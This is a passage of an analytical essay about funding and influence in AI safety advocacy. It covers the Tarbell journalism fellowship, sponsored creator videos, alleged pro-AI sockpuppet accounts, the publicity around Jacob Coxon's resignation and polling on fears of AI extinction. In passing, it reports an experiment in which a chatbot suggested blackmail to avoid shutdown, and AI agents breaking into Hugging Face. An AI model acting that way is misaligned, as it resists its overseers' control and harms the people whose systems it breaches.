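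Tarbell responds that it keeps a strict firewall between its funding and its fellows' work. Neither Tarbell nor its donors assign stories or choose angles, and the fellows answer to editors in their newsrooms.

### Does Tarbell pay $7,600 an article?

The most widely repeated criticism of Tarbell is The Dossier's claim that the organisation pays journalists an average of more than $7,600 for "every single article it bankrolls". The Dossier attributes the figure to Tarbell's public accounts, but gives neither the total nor the number of articles used to calculate it.

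An average of $7,600 per story grant is plausible. In 2025 these grants ranged from $1,000 to $15,000, and Tarbell planned to give out $350,000, enough for about 46 grants of that average size. The maximum has since risen to $20,000, according to CASW's *Tarbell Grants for AI Journalism*, a notice for science writers.

That figure is probably far too high as an average for all the articles Tarbell pays for, because they include the fellows' articles. A fellow on $70,000 who published one article a week during a nine-month placement would cost about $1,800 an article. Tarbell also spends more on fellowships than on story grants. Sixteen fellows at $70,000 each would cost $1.1 million, about three times what Tarbell planned to spend on story grants that year.

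A grant doesn't always correspond to one article either. Tarbell supported an investigation of the arms company Anduril's ambitions in Britain that both the Bureau of Investigative Journalism and Politico published. A fellow on $70,000 earns $7,600 in less than six weeks, so that sum would be a modest fee for a long investigation but a very good one for a short explainer.

The claim was exaggerated as it spread. Amuse on X, a supporter of the AI industry, published a newsletter article called *The Data Center Fear Factory and the Money That Quietly Runs It*. Its headline says that "Anti-Data Center Journalists" earn $7,600 to $20,000 an article. The Dossier had given $7,600 as an average, but the headline presents it as the minimum, although Tarbell's smallest grants are $1,000.

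The Dossier also says the money buys coverage that treats AI as "a slow-motion apocalypse". Tarbell's fundraising page, *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, lists 12 stories that Tarbell is proud to have supported. One warns that AI could help someone engineer a pandemic, and two are about how to test models for safety. The others include reports on AI's energy use, gambling software, a government agency's interest in Elon Musk's chatbot, and a leading scientist who left the United States for China. None of the headlines mentions extinction. Tarbell chose the list to impress donors, so it may not be typical, but it offers little to donors who want apocalyptic coverage.

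### The complaint from OpenAI

The dispute that drew most attention to the fellowship began in autumn 2025, when a Tarbell fellow at NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against non-profits that criticised it, including FLI. According to *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025), OpenAI complained privately to NBC that the reporter's salary came from an organisation that FLI helped to fund. NBC then added a disclosure to the article.

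OpenAI was right about the connection, and NBC should have disclosed it to readers on the day of publication. But the connection was weaker than it sounds. Future of Life Institute's *Tarbell* (2025) records that the institute's $150,000 was for the story grants, not the fellowship, although money for one programme makes it easier to pay for another. OpenAI complained about who had paid for the story, not about its accuracy. Crosson took this as a sign that the company would rather discredit the reporting than answer it.

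People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC and The Verge's parent company told Tani that the fellows work under those outlets' editors. An executive at another outlet that has worked with Tarbell accused OpenAI of "looking for a conspiracy, instead of inward". Tani credited the fellows with real scoops, some favourable to AI and some critical of Anthropic as well as OpenAI, but advised editors to think twice about reporters paid by an organisation with a point of view. His employer, Semafor, had taken a Tarbell fellow but ended the agreement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work. A media ethics expert he asked for an opinion declined because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

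### Has the money changed the coverage?

Several critics think the fellowship has shaped coverage of AI. The conservative Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reviewed articles by the 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent subjects. The fellows had also written about chatbots that might encourage self-harm, deepfakes, cheating, bias and the energy used by data centres. They sometimes wrote favourable stories too. The fellow at the *South China Morning Post* reported that AI had made a Chinese company's research more efficient, and a few days later covered a study suggesting that flattery from AI models could harm people's mental health.

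You would expect any AI reporter to cover these subjects in 2025, and several of them matter more to AI ethics scholars than to people who worry about extinction. Showing that the money made a difference would require comparing the fellows' articles with those of other reporters on the same beat, preferably in the same newsrooms. None of the Examiner, The Dossier or Amuse on X did this. Until someone does, the claim that Tarbell's money changes what reporters say about AI is unproven.

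A comparison like that could miss an increase in the amount of AI coverage. NBC announced major layoffs a month after it took on its Tarbell fellow. A newsroom that is cutting staff may be unable to afford a reporter who covers only AI, but will accept one if somebody else pays. Even if the fellow writes exactly what any other AI reporter would have written, the newsroom will publish more stories about AI than it otherwise would have, and fewer about subjects without a sponsor. This is agenda-setting as McCombs and Shaw described it, and Tarbell hopes to achieve it.

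The donors could also influence coverage through the choice of whom to fund, which Amuse on X calls "selection power". Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology who has no obvious stake in the dispute, made the same point, noting that Tarbell has already picked the fellows by the time the firewall takes effect. Tarbell says on its website that it looks for excellent journalism and an understanding of AI, "not ideological alignment". Understanding and alignment could be hard to separate in practice, since Tarbell may believe that people who understand AI will take its risks seriously.

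Amuse on X's author applied for a Tarbell grant and said beforehand that a rejection would show Tarbell was buying a viewpoint. One rejection would show very little, because most grant programmes turn down most applicants. A better test would compare all the proposals Tarbell accepted with those it refused, to see whether optimists with equally good ideas were accepted less often.

An outside panel of journalists scores applications for the story grants, and Tarbell's staff decide when the judges disagree. Creative Writing News lists five judges, three of whom have ties to Tarbell. Shakeel Hashim edits Transformer, and Casey Newton co-hosts the podcast that will receive $480,000. Timothy B. Lee edits the newsletter Understanding AI, where Tarbell supported a reporter until Lee took over paying the reporter's salary, according to the newsletter's *We're building a different kind of AI newsroom*.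 These ties make it harder to describe the panel as independent, though they don't show that the judges favour any kind of story, and Newton's grant came after he had served on the panel.

Some of Tarbell's supporters are also its fellows' sources. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, recommended a $10,000 donation after several Tarbell journalists had interviewed him. He found their questions better prepared than those of more senior reporters, and often more critical, and thought their articles contained fewer errors. He is in a good position to judge whether articles about his own field are accurate, but a newspaper would not normally let the people it interviews contribute to its reporters' pay. (Tarbell returned this donation and others in September 2026 for an unrelated reason: the website that had collected them had hired Caroline Ellison, a former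 associate of Sam Bankman-Fried.)

Other funders use similar methods for different ends. The Ford Foundation has given $525,000 for a programme to train 1,000 journalists, and its *Pulitzer Center on Crisis Reporting* states that one aim is to refocus policy debate on "real-world stories rather than hypothetical scenarios". That is a more explicit attempt to steer coverage, in this case away from extinction, than anything in Tarbell's firewall policy. OpenAI and Microsoft have together offered local newsrooms $10 million, half in cash and half in credits for their products, according to MediaPost's *Newsrooms Receive AI Grants Funded By OpenAI and Microsoft*. The money pays for two-year fellows who mostly help newspapers use AI in their business. These fellows don't report on AI companies, but an editor who depends on OpenAI for software and staff might hesitate to annoy the company.

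### Sponsored videos and creator programmes

Advocates began paying online creators more recently, and they did so because few people were watching their own videos. ControlAI, the London group that briefs legislators, received just over 8,000 views for everything on its YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with a YouTuber drew 1.6 million. An episode it sponsored of SciShow, the science channel of the author Hank Green, drew 1.8 million. These figures come from The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), a reprint of a *Washington Post* report. (The *Post* has a content partnership with OpenAI, which it disclosed in the article.)

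The article doesn't say what ControlAI paid for either video. FLI has been more open about its budget. It planned to spend $100,000 a month on creators through a "digital media accelerator", and had funded 30 projects by April 2026. A full year at that rate would cost $1.2 million, compared with the $8 million FLI spent on Protect What's Human.

Other programmes train creators. The Frame Fellowship, in the San Francisco Bay Area, supported about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks, including former climate activists and someone who had made videos about books. At least 60 per cent of what they published during the fellowship had to be about AI's effects on society, but the rule did not dictate their conclusions or require them to mention extinction. One fellow, Janet Oganah, whose TikTok audience is about 70 per cent women, mainly made videos about AI and jobs.

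Plz Don't Kill Us, the July 2026 bootcamp that MIRI helped to fund, required even less. Residents lived rent-free for the month and had to make a daily video of at least 15 seconds. It could be about anything, provided it was not needlessly cruel or carelessly wrong. According to Transformer, the organisers tried hard to persuade residents that they did not have to discuss AI. One organiser, Ronny Fernandez, thought that a programme of this kind would become "an indoctrination camp" by accident unless its organisers worked to prevent it.

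The organisers were generous partly because they hoped some residents would eventually become famous and stay friends with them. "If we ever need to call on them, then we can," said keltan, an organiser who also works for MIRI. A resident who made cooking videos for two years and then, as a favour, made one about superintelligence would be more persuasive than someone reading an advertisement.

In September 2026 the physicist and YouTuber Sabine Hossenfelder described a sponsorship offer that came with prescribed sentences and references. A list of references can help a busy presenter get the facts right, but with prescribed sentences the audience would mistake the sponsor's words for the judgement of a scientist they trust. Her account gives one side of a private negotiation, and a single offer can't show how common such terms are.

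Creators also have a reason to exaggerate that is unrelated to sponsors, because alarming titles can attract more viewers. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety for more than 300,000 subscribers, told the Frame fellows about a video on an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Few people watched it at first. He then changed "blackmail" to "murder" in the title, based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views.

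### Build American AI and the meme accounts

The AI industry's supporters also pay for online persuasion. Build American AI, a non-profit funded by Leading the Future, has paid creators for videos, so neither side can credibly object to the practice itself.

A more serious accusation concerns anonymous accounts. *A Pro-AI Super PAC's Secret Meme Sockpuppets*, by the journalist Taylor Lorenz and Tyler Johnston, links Leading the Future to several accounts on X that mocked its opponents with crude memes. Johnston is himself an opponent, since he runs the Midas Project, which campaigns against what it sees as misconduct by AI companies.

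One of the accounts, "Doomers are dumb", appeared in July 2025, ten days after Build American AI filed its incorporation papers in Nevada. For three months it posted ordinary jokes. In October, around the time Build American AI began campaigning publicly, the account switched to AI. "Jonathan Doomer", who claimed to have quit his job to warn people about the technology, began posting about AI the same day, and "Doomers are dumb" started quarrelling with him.

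The dates would be a strange coincidence if the accounts were unconnected, but they don't prove who ran them. If the same people were behind both, they invented a foolish advocate to win arguments against him. None of the advocates' programmes described above involves anything comparable. Frame and Plz Don't Kill Us featured real people under their own names or established pseudonyms, and the audience could look up who had invited them.

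### A test for both sides

Paid messengers on both sides can be judged by who controls the script, whether the audience is told who paid, and whether the recipient is free to disagree with the funder. It would be unfair to call one side's messengers journalists and educators and the other's propagandists merely because of what they say.

Tarbell discloses its funding fairly well. It lists its donors, refuses anonymous gifts of more than $10,000, and is named in a line at the end of each story it funds. Most readers probably scroll past this line, as the Dossier complains. The line also doesn't mention that Coefficient Giving funds Tarbell, and NBC's delay shows that the system relies on each newsroom to notice a conflict. Build American AI can keep its donors secret, and an anonymous meme account gives no sign that it might have a sponsor. American rules on paid endorsements were designed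 mainly for people who sell products, so a creator paid to promote an opinion may not have a clear legal duty to disclose the payment.

The evidence about who controls the script is strongest for the fellows, although the people who described how newsrooms supervise them would not discuss it on the record. For sponsored videos, a contract that viewers never see usually sets out who has control. ControlAI and Build American AI could settle the question by publishing the instructions they send to creators.

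Freedom to disagree is the hardest of the three to fake. Green told the *Post* that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", which no sponsor trying to spread fear of extinction would have wanted. He had also interviewed critics of AI hype on his personal channel, without sponsorship. But he made the remark to a newspaper, so a viewer who saw only the SciShow episode would not have heard it. The fellows' critical stories about Anthropic are better evidence of this freedom, because Tarbell paid for that work and its largest donors have invested in Anthropic.

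Transformer meets the standard for disclosure and, at least in its written policy, for independence. Its *Editorial standards and ethics* (2025) names Coefficient Giving as its main funder, promises to mention the connection in stories about its funders, and bars funders from reviewing articles. It also acknowledges the magazine's starting assumption that AI might soon reshape society and could pose severe risks. Transformer's article about Plz Don't Kill Us disclosed the magazine's link to Tarbell and was unflattering about the bootcamp. It described a party at which guests volunteered to be waterboarded, and quoted an adviser to MIRI who had told the movement that "everyone hates you guys".

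Transformer does not let a reporter with a significant conflict of interest, such as a spouse who works for an AI company, cover that company directly. The reporter may write about its competitors or the wider industry, but the article must disclose the conflict. The disclosure rule covers romantic and financial relationships but not friendships, which is normal for a newspaper in a large city. But friendship may influence coverage more than money does in the AI safety movement, whose members share donors, conference venues and houses, and whose bootcamp aimed to befriend future celebrities.

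## Was Jacob Coxon's 2026 resignation a publicity campaign?

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 reached far more people than any sponsored video, and critics soon claimed that the AI safety movement had staged it. They are partly right. Coxon prepared his announcement, advocates he knew helped spread it, and a communications firm probably booked some of his interviews. But nobody has published evidence that anyone else decided he should resign or told him what to say.

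### From the resignation to the New York hearing

Coxon, who is 27 and British, worked on pretraining, the stage at which a language model learns from huge amounts of text, images and code. He joined OpenAI in 2023 and moved to Anthropic in May 2026, according to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*. Reports of how long he stayed at Anthropic range from six weeks to four months. If he started in May, he stayed between three and a little over four months, so four months is about right and six weeks is too short.

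In July he signed the Pacing the Frontier letter. He also told his bosses at Anthropic about his concerns and considered a safety job there, but concluded that even this would make him "complicit in the race". Before leaving he met Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, who told him quitting was the right decision. In a *Wall Street Journal* profile, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, Coxon said he had made up his mind alone and only then asked friends and members of the AI safety community for advice.

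Coxon announced his resignation on X on Tuesday 8 September, the day after Labor Day. Stanciuc (2026) summarised his argument the next morning in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate, though he did not call it fake. In his view, researchers who saw the dangers carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster, and private companies should not be making this decision alone.

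The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper that the investor Peter Thiel co-founded, later examined the first hour. It reported that Coxon's account was less than a week old and had no followers or earlier posts. The *Journal* published an interview with him 18 minutes before the thread appeared. Three accounts reposted it within 15 minutes, including those of Kokotajlo and Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, which had helped with Pacing the Frontier.

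On Wednesday 9 September, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic publicly agreed with Coxon, and Coxon gave interviews to Axios and Fox News. Bret Baier of Fox asked him whether he had worked with any third parties on "this whistleblowing and coming out", and Coxon replied, "Not at all." Pearl (2026) noted in *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* that somebody created a Wikipedia article about Coxon the same day. Coxon also appeared in Wired and on CBS News and MSNBC within two days of his post.

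Dario Amodei published his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, and the Trump administration began attacking effective altruism two days later. On 24 September the online publication Pirate Wires reported that a communications firm had been booking Coxon's interviews. By then his thread had more than 170 million views. On 5 October he testified to the New York City Council at the request of its speaker, Julie Menin. Boursorama's *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) reports that he called the companies extremely reckless and asked them to slow down so that computer scientists had time to learn how to control the models.

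### What Pirate Wires reported

The firm was DEY. Ideas + Influence, which also works for Yudkowsky and MIRI. Pirate Wires covers technology and politics from Silicon Valley, and its founder, Mike Solana, has also worked for the venture capital firm Founders Fund, so it is no more neutral than Transformer. According to a summary by Asianet Newsable, Pirate Wires relied on two people familiar with the matter and an email in which DEY. tried to book Coxon for an interview. Coxon isn't on the firm's public client list, and neither he nor DEY. immediately replied to Pirate Wires' questions.

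DEY. has represented people who fear that AI could cause human extinction, but also Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher and one of the best-known critics of that fear. According to RedState, the firm's clients also include the Gates Foundation, the Open Society Foundations and the Ford Foundation. Still, DEY. already worked for MIRI, so it had an obvious interest in Coxon's success.

The date of the email is important, and published descriptions of it differ. Asianet Newsable describes an attempt to book Coxon "for an interview on Sept. 9", which leaves open whether DEY. sent the message before or after he resigned. RedState uses almost the same words but adds that the email itself is dated 9 September, which would place it after the post. If RedState is right, the email shows only that Coxon had professional help by the second day, when much of the American press wanted to speak to him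 and many people in his position would have accepted help.

A more serious allegation is that DEY. "preemptively booked" Nate Soares of MIRI for interviews that overlapped with Coxon going public. Pirate Wires attributed this claim to a single unnamed source with direct knowledge in the announcement of its story, which SmokingJoe (2026) copied to the conservative forum Free Republic in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public*. If this is true, the firm knew about the resignation in advance and prepared to use it on behalf of an existing client. That would not mean DEY. had planned the resignation, since Coxon had been asking advocates for advice and any of them could have told the firm.

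Coxon's denial to Fox is hard to defend if DEY. was already working with him. RedState reports that he made a narrower denial to the *Washington Post*, saying he had not worked with any organisation to promote the announcement before he posted it. Pirate Wires' main finding does not contradict that denial, because DEY. could have started helping him later. RedState replies that Baier had asked about the whole rollout. Baier's words could refer only to the decision to go public, but most viewers would have taken Coxon's answer to mean that he was managing by himself.

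Pirate Wires complained that the public should know who was behind a warning that was influencing national policy. It did not dispute what Coxon said about the danger of AI. The demand is reasonable, and Coxon could have met it with one sentence about DEY on Fox News. The most useful facts now would be when the firm started working with him and who, if anyone, paid it.

### What kind of help did he have?

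Critics often treat several kinds of involvement as the same, though the evidence for each is very different. They would count an adviser who hears about a resignation beforehand, a publicist who answers the phone afterwards, an old friend and a secret organiser all as "the network".

| Involvement | On the record | From unnamed sources | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help before the post | Coxon asked advocates for advice, and Kokotajlo approved of his decision | DEY. booked Soares in advance for overlapping interviews | Advocates chose the date for maximum effect |
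| Help after the post | Coxon said that about ten people in a group chat helped to spread it | DEY. booked interviews for Coxon | Publicists were responsible for the scale of the reaction |
| Shared social circles | Coxon lived in a house where rationalists and future AI staff met | Nothing significant | He took jobs at AI companies in order to change them from inside |
| Central direction | Nothing | Nothing | A network of donors and organisations planned the resignation to win support for a slowdown |

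The group chat belongs partly in the first row. According to RedState, Coxon said he gathered its members after posting. But strangers do not find an account with no followers within 15 minutes, so Kokotajlo and Calvin had probably heard that the thread was coming or received a link at once. Both work for organisations that campaign on AI. Coxon may have thought of them as friends rather than third parties, but a critic can fairly object that they were both.

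The *Journal* interview also shows that Coxon prepared. Even if the Stanford Review has the order wrong and the article came out a few minutes after the thread, he must have spoken to the reporter before he posted. He was trying to get attention, which is normal for someone who resigns in public. But a person can arrange an interview without a publicist, and nothing published so far connects this one to DEY.

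Ten friends and a publicist are not enough to explain 170 million views, since the movement had most of the same people and money when earlier researchers resigned with similar warnings. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares two of them. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team at Anthropic, wrote in February 2026 that "the world is in peril", and his post drew about 1 million views in two days.

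Lichtenberg's main explanation is timing. Public opinion turned against new data centres in February and March 2026, around the time Sharma left. By September, 64 per cent of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey thought building them rapidly was not a good thing. AI agents had also broken into Hugging Face that summer. Coxon's audience was therefore already suspicious of AI companies, though often because of electricity bills.

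He also considers an "availability cascade", a term from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In such a cascade, people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and their reaction spreads it further. A few early reposts can start one almost by accident. The group chat may therefore have mattered more than its size suggests, since a thread from an unknown account might have gone unnoticed without those first reposts. But cascades can spread true claims as well as false ones, and people who start one cannot reliably do it again.

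### The Stanford Review's investigation

In October the Stanford Review alleged that effective altruists used the Hugging Face attack, Pacing the Frontier and, finally, Coxon's resignation in a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. Its facts about the first hour of Coxon's thread are the most valuable part of the investigation, because they are specific and checkable. They support the claim that some advocates were ready to help.

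Most of the rest of the investigation describes connections between people. It reports that a leader of Guidelight AI Standards, the other non-profit behind the open letter, has had an Effective Altruism Forum account since 2015. It also lists similar accounts for the founders of METR and Redwood Research, along with former employers, marriages and past relationships. Many of these people do know one another, but a few donors fund most of this field, so a search like this would connect almost any two people in it, whether or not they had planned anything together.

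Some of the connections are also weaker than they look. The Review counts the time that Steven Adler, Guidelight's other leader, spent working at the Roots of Progress Institute as a link to effective altruism, but that institute exists to promote technological and industrial progress. The Review says that Jaan Tallinn founded and leads the Future of Life Institute, but he was one of several founders, and Max Tegmark is its president. It also reports that Anthropic ranks among the top donors to two members of Congress who introduced AI bills in July. American companies may not donate directly to candidates for Congress, so such rankings normally count donations from a company's employees and from any political committee those employees fund.

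The Review makes a more important error in describing Pacing the Frontier. It says the letter called on the government to slow AI development, but the letter asked only for tools to control the pace. The mistake makes the July letter and the September resignation look like steps towards a single demand.

The Review offers no message setting the date, no draft that someone else wrote for Coxon, and no payment. It would need evidence of this kind to show central direction. It concludes by asking whether AI safety is a cover for the network's "ultimate motives", but does not say what those might be.

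### Ben Goertzel's critique

Goertzel (2026), an AI researcher who helped to popularise the term AGI and is trying to build it, made a more careful case soon after the resignation. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, he argues that Coxon was a "long-time AGI doomer" who joined the industry and then chose his moment to speak, rather than a programmer who became frightened by his own work.

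The claim about Coxon's earlier views is largely correct. He read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school and later lived at Newspeak House, a London residence for people interested in technology and politics. Goertzel dates his fellowship there to 2021, before either of his AI jobs. Coxon introduced himself in his resignation post as someone who had spent three years doing pretraining research, and a reader could easily assume that the work had changed his mind. But he discussed his background with the *Journal* within days, and wrote on X that he relates to the rationalists, though not to the polyamory or veganism that some of them practise.

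Goertzel also reports a claim that Coxon received a $20,159 scholarship in 2022 from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. The figure comes from the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that investigates charities, and Goertzel calls it "online gossip" because the records of individual recipients no longer seem to be public. If it is accurate, the movement's largest donors supported Coxon four years before he resigned. They could have encouraged an interest he already had, but the scholarship is weak evidence about who arranged a post in 2026.

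Goertzel's inference about why Coxon joined the industry is the least convincing part of his argument. He points out that 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation with the same donors, has long told people who worry about AI to take jobs at the leading companies and influence them from within, and he concludes that Coxon did this. But Coxon spent three years making models more capable, which is an odd choice for someone sent to restrain the companies building them. A friend told the *Journal* that he had tried to persuade Coxon to leave pretraining because it could be dangerous for the world, but that Coxon had stayed. Will DePue, a former colleague at OpenAI, remembered Coxon as a "normal researcher" who was not especially vocal about safety.

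### Did Coxon mean it?

Even Goertzel thinks that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt". The evidence most often cited for his sincerity is financial. According to AInauten's *Scoop*, Coxon told Axios that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested (become his to keep), so he had nothing to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". This answers one version of the marketing charge, that employees talk about extinction to enrich themselves, at least as far as Anthropic is concerned.

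According to RedState, he still holds shares in OpenAI. He could profit from those if frightening people about AI raises the value of every AI company. But his post accused OpenAI by name of acting irresponsibly, and a slowdown would probably reduce the value of its shares. Giving up the Anthropic shares also made a good news story and gave Coxon a public role. Goertzel quotes him as telling TIME that he hopes to do work like that of Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios of how AI may develop. The money he gave up is therefore strong evidence against greed, but weaker evidence against a wish for influence. How much it should affect our judgment of the warning itself is a separate question.

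Coxon's earlier links to the movement also help his case, because he worried about superintelligence as a schoolboy and so did not invent the worry in 2026 to become famous. But they make him a weaker witness to what the technology is like from the inside, because he arrived expecting danger. He rejects the word "whistleblower" because he says he revealed no company secrets and only repeated in public what AI researchers say in private.

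Hubinger's reply is good evidence that Coxon described his colleagues accurately. Hubinger gave his own estimate of the risk and wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", and that Anthropic was not clearly on track to find one. He leads alignment science at the company and had little reason to embarrass it. Two more safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, supported Coxon's account, and Benton called it "broadly accurate".

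These men are not entirely independent witnesses. Benton and Coxon competed together for Britain at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Benton had left Anthropic for METR a couple of weeks earlier. Hubinger used to work at MIRI. Their agreement confirms that serious people inside Anthropic hold this belief, but it does not show how common the belief is among other staff or whether it is correct.

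### The attack on effective altruism

On Monday 14 September, ten days before the Pirate Wires report about DEY., Trump told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that "the robots will not be taking over" and that "the whole thing is a hoax". *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) collects this and other attacks made over two days. Trump compared fears about AI to "Russiagate" and to his own impeachments. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Defense Department, told Fox News that effective altruism and the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. David Sacks brought back his phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex" and argued that the movement's organisations wanted rules that would weaken the United States against its competitors.

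Scribner presents the campaign as a response to Coxon and to several other prominent calls for slower development, including those from AI company leaders. The administration wanted to protect its policy of developing AI faster than China. Effective altruism was a convenient target because Sam Bankman-Fried, its best-known supporter, had gone to prison for fraud, but the label was not a very accurate description of the people calling for restraint. Neither Dario Amodei nor his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, has identified as an effective altruist, though the company's early staff and funders had close ties to the movement.

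"Hoax" is also a much stronger accusation than any in the reporting about Coxon, because it implies that the people who raised the alarm knew it was false. Pirate Wires alleged that he had concealed some help with publicity, and Goertzel alleged that he belonged to an ideological group with a practised media strategy, but neither claimed that he was lying about his fears.

Other supporters of the AI industry told the *Journal* that his exit was part of a coordinated plot to win global rules that would favour the biggest companies. This theory does not fit Nvidia or Meta, which are among the biggest. Nvidia's Huang said he admired Coxon's courage but condemned predictions of armageddon as irresponsible, and Meta's Zuckerberg argued against a broad slowdown.

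Advocates responded mainly by pointing to how AI companies treat their own staff. Zvi argues that companies which wanted to spread fear for marketing, or to capture regulators, would let worried employees talk freely. He says they instead discourage staff from discussing the subject, mostly through social pressure and sometimes by withholding permission, and he thinks this is especially common at Anthropic. As evidence, he cites interviews about existential risk by Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, in which most of the speakers were former employees. He also mentions Robert O'Callahan, who resigned from Google after Coxon's resignation. O'Callahan left because his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper.

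The argument works better against the marketing charge than against the claim that advocates coordinated Coxon's publicity, which Zvi's answer doesn't address. Hubinger, who spoke out while working at Anthropic, is also an awkward exception to it.

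## Has advocacy changed what the public and politicians attend to?

Americans worry about AI more than they did in 2021, and in September 2026 two members of Congress were preparing a bill to ban superintelligence. Advocates had worked for both changes. But in the same years ChatGPT appeared, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the AI industry spent heavily on politics, so advocacy isn't the only possible cause.

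### Extinction in the news

Little newspaper coverage of AI is about extinction. The largest count, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), covers English-language articles that national news outlets in 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. GPT-4o picked out the articles that reported harms or risks from AI, then summarised and categorised each harm. Of the 16,312 articles it picked out, 7.24 per cent mentioned existential risk, a category that included loss of control over AI. Risks to society, such as job losses and election disinformation, appeared in 50.6 per cent, and legal problems, such as discrimination and invasion of privacy, in 32.9 per cent. One article could count in several categories.

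These percentages exclude articles that reported no harm. The researchers started with 42,853 articles about AI, and roughly 1,180 of them, less than 3 per cent, mentioned existential risk.

The figures are rough. Two of the researchers coded 1,060 harms by hand and agreed almost perfectly, but GPT-4o had put about 15 per cent of the same harms in a plainly wrong category. The researchers could also read only about a quarter of the articles they had found, partly because of paywalls, so they probably missed much of what politicians read. Still, only a very large error would bring 7 per cent anywhere near 50.

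Broader categories can make extinction look more prominent than it was. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a second study of the same years, compared news coverage in six countries using a list of risks drawn up at MIT. It placed 20 per cent of the American articles in the category "AI system safety, failures and limitations". That category includes ordinary malfunctions as well as extinction, so the figure doesn't measure coverage of extinction alone. Left-leaning outlets, for example, wrote about ChatGPT's crude guardrails, while right-leaning ones wrote more about AI annihilating humankind.

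Neither study recorded whom the articles quoted or what prompted them, so neither can separate the influence of advocates from that of companies or events. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) comes closer because it looked at opinion pieces, whose authors are named. It searched leading Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 and found 74 that were really about AI. Three academics read and classified them. Eleven pieces argued mainly about long-term risk (existential or hypothetical dangers), 31 about short-term risk, and 32 about no risk.

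In Sweden, the public case for worrying about extinction came mostly from a handful of professors. Academics wrote eight of the eleven pieces on long-term risk, and people from both universities and industry wrote two more. One mathematician wrote four of the eleven. Campaign organisations and politicians wrote none. One of the study's researchers had published a piece arguing that scares about AI hide the real problems, so her colleagues classified her articles. The distinction between academics and advocates is not always clear, though. The study mentions Max Tegmark as a Swedish physics professor whom the national media consult as an expert, but he is also president of FLI.

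Readers can't tell from a byline why an editor wanted the article that week. Bruinsma and colleagues cite research by Xian and others, who found that coverage of generative AI spikes around technical breakthroughs and policy debates. An advocate may have started the policy debate or only been available to comment on it. To find out, a researcher would have to record what prompted each article, such as a product launch, an accident or an open letter, and whose account of it the reporter used.

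Concern about losing control of AI had also entered the news long before the letters of 2023. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) cites an analysis of 30 years of *New York Times* articles, completed years before ChatGPT, that found this concern growing. The paper's own study of news articles, tweets and interviews from 2018 to 2024 identifies whether to slow AI down or speed it up as one of the main disputes, but doesn't show who persuaded whom.

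### What the polls measure

Awareness, agreement and salience are different things, but people sometimes treat them as the same when quoting polls. A person can have heard that AI might cause human extinction without believing it, or believe it and still vote based on food prices.

Awareness is the hardest of the three to find good figures for. The view count of Jacob Coxon's resignation thread is a poor guide, because one person can account for several views, and a view may last only a second. People probably know little about AI. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and found little factual knowledge of AI and automation, and widespread pessimism.

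General unease about AI is easier to track. Daily Kos' *Where do people fit into an AI future* (2025) cites Pew Research Center figures that put the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI at 50 per cent in 2025, up 13 points from 2021. Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026) put the figure at 63 per cent of voters in July 2026. The two pollsters surveyed different groups, so the difference may not be a real increase. These answers also don't specify what people are concerned about, though in a July 2025 poll, two-thirds of Americans thought AI would eliminate more jobs than it created.

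Most Americans now say they see some danger from AI when pollsters ask specifically about human survival. The London research firm Public First (not Public First Action, the American campaign group that Anthropic funds) surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17 per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* used the total of all three groups in its headline; the first two total 37 per cent. Supporters of the two main parties gave similar answers, which is unusual for a politically contested question.

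David Shor's figure from the same month, 64 per cent, is close to Politico's total. But it concerns whether AI "could" pose a threat to humanity's survival, and a person may think such a threat is likely and still expect humanity to deal with it.

### How wording inflates concern

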